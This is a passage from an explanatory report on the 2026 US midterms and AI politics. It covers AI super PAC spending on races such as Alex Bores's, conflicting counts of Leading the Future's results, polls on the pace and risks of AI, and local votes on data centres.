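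The administration's measures against Anthropic showed that it hasn't wanted every AI company to move fast. Trump's movement is also divided. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on AI, David Sacks, represented Big Tech.

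Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a determined minority. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the midterms that this protects AI companies from strict federal rules. But it also makes it harder for Congress to override state laws, which is the industry's other goal.

### Alex Bores and Public First

The most expensive fight of 2026 was over one House seat in New York. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman running for the seat, had co-written the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Leading the Future made him its first target, seven months before the Democratic primary in June.

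Public First supported him. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded this rival network to help candidates who want stricter rules. Much of its money comes from people who build AI. Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm, according to Gage. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic's donations came on the condition that they not be spent on elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself.

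*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, while Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's spending may therefore have helped defeat Bores, an author of an AI law, without gaining a vote against such laws.

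Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. Brockman had planned to give it another $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he wouldn't give again. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Who won the midterms?

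Published counts of how Leading the Future did on 3 November look contradictory.

| | Bloomberg | Gage |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | $27.9 million |
| What the spending figure covers | The network's spending, without a breakdown | Spending for or against candidates for Congress, as filed by 6 November, including a few allied groups |
| Results | 41 of 48 candidates elected | All three lost |
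| Which races | Every candidate for Congress it backed | Only competitive general-election races it chose to enter |

The two spending figures probably differ because a super PAC pays for more than advertisements about candidates for Congress. It pays staff and consultants, for instance, and Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which Gage's figure leaves out. Filings can also lag behind spending. Gage gives $3.2 million as the recorded spending on one Senate race in South Carolina, but also cites a press figure of $4.8 million.

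The group's bank balance supports a total spending figure closer to Bloomberg's. The group had more than $70 million at the beginning of 2026, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, and Stan reports that it had just over $20 million at the end of the campaign. So it must have spent roughly $50 million, plus the amount of any new donations.

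The two sets of results are also compatible. Two of the 48 races were still undecided when Bloomberg counted, which leaves five defeats, and those could include Gage's three. The three were Darline Graham, who ran for the Senate in South Carolina, and the House candidates Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Most of the winners ran in safe seats and would probably have won without any help.

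*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much safe seats can improve a record. Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Gage's count is therefore the better guide to whether Leading the Future can change a result, though it covers only three races. Bloomberg's count is more useful for judging how many members of Congress now have a reason to listen to the group.

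Some of the candidates it backed may not do what it wants. Byron Donalds, whom it supported for governor of Florida, later came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the biggest recipients of its money, wants federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids".

Public First's results look worse in Bloomberg's count. The group spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. But the winners include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law and won a competitive seat. Carson called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

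The candidates' party explains the results better than their positions on AI do. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and all three of Leading the Future's defeated candidates were Republicans. Public First supported candidates from both parties for the same reason, but its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had helped in the primaries, beat a Republican supported by Public First. If voters had mainly been choosing between more and less AI regulation, the Republican should have won.

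A few groups campaigned against the industry's political allies. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost, but Gage warns that most were Republicans in a bad year for their party.

The networks' own behaviour is better evidence that AI money had become a liability. Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates after the primaries. In South Carolina, where Leading the Future's allies spent heavily at the end of the race, the winning Democrat had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message had not resonated where the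 party needed it to.

### Does the public want AI to slow down?

What Americans say they want from AI depends on what pollsters ask. The most direct question about pace appears in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Gallup asked about rules, and NBC News asked about risks in a poll described in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society in a survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, asked about superhuman AI.

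| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, published September 2025 | US adults | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% fast and without regulation |
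| Fox News, 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | How fast is the use of AI moving? | 60% too quickly; about 30% at the right pace; 6% too slowly |
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% yes; 34% say the opposite |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad; 42% good |
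| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | About two-thirds more harm |

Each question is an imperfect measure of what people think about AGI. Fox asked about the use of AI, and someone tired of chatbots at work might answer "too quickly" without wanting research to slow down. Gallup's respondents accepted slower progress in exchange for safety rules, which isn't quite the same as wanting slower progress. The Future of Life Institute grouped people who want proof of safety first with people who never want superhuman AI, and few people would tell a pollster they want superhuman AI that hasn't been shown to be safe.

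None of these questions mentioned the strongest reason for speed, that people will die of diseases that an earlier AGI might have cured. Some respondents might change their minds if they heard it, but for most of the public to favour speed, many more would have to switch than usually do when a question's wording changes slightly. Only 6% of Fox's respondents thought AI was moving too slowly, whereas about a third of the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 preferred a faster pace. That survey asked a different question, but the researchers seem much keener on speed than the public.

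Many Republicans also fear losing control of AI. In early March, 52% of registered voters told Fox's pollsters that they were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* puts the figure at 58% among Republicans and 61% among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. In the ABC poll in October, however, only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, compared with 40% of Democrats and 33% of all adults. It is hard to say whether Republicans had changed their minds, because the polls asked about different fears and Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" before the second one.

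People also judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on society. In the same ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% bad. In March, 56% of NBC's respondents had used AI in the previous two months, so many of the people who want more caution are also the industry's customers. Neither party is widely trusted to provide that caution. In the NBC poll, 20% said Republicans were better at handling AI, 19% chose Democrats, and most of the rest saw no difference or thought neither was doing a good job.

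### Is a vote against a data centre a vote against AGI?

In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and went against the industry in 40 of them. Over half were in Ohio. Most measures were less strict than a ban. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes many as applying only above a certain size or for a period such as 180 days. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports a count for the whole of 2026 by Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, in which 46 of the 47 measures decided so far had gone against the industry.

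Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception in November. Builders had already started work on a large data centre in the town, which has roughly 800 people. The mayor and the chamber of commerce opposed extra hurdles for industrial projects, and about three-quarters of voters then rejected them, according to Thornton and Ford in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*.

Most towns that held these votes already had somebody objecting to a data centre, so the 40 results aren't a representative sample of the country. National surveys also show opposition, but by smaller margins. The NBC exit poll found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that 65% of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults said the same in August.

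Those researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often, at 28%, followed by noise and other effects on daily life at 15%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% mentioned utility bills. A person who wants AGI soon could also object to a building's noise or its use of the town's water.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes an exit poll in which voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. This doesn't show which opinion came first. People may dislike data centres because they fear AI, or they may have started thinking about AI when a data centre came to their area.

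The best-known figure from the NBC exit poll is the 56% of voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so nobody can tell how many were thinking of superintelligence. Voters could also call several issues important, and AI and data centres came last of the five listed, behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

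Local limits on data centres might slow AGI even if the people who voted for them never thought about AGI. Many of the new caps are 25 megawatts, while the Stratos project in Utah would use up to 9,000, or 360 times as much. No town with such a cap could host one of the largest training centres. But analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* thought projects might move to other states. The limits would seriously affect AI only if so many places refused data centres that companies ran short of sites with enough power.

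### Where is opinion warmer?

Americans are unusually wary of AI. In a November 2025 survey for the public relations firm Edelman, 32% of Americans said they trusted AI and 17% wanted to see more of it in everyday life, compared with 87% and 54% of people in China. Brazilians also trusted AI much more than Americans did, while people in Britain and Germany were almost as doubtful as Americans.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. One likely reason is that people in much of Asia have seen incomes rise quickly as new technology arrived.

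Advocates of speed could take some comfort from this, since it suggests that people's fears depend partly on how they expect to fare. But in the median country in Pew's survey, only 16% were mainly excited, and the largest group felt concern and excitement equally. Both surveys also asked about AI in general, so a favorable answer may mean that someone likes a translation app, not that they want a machine that surpasses everyone.
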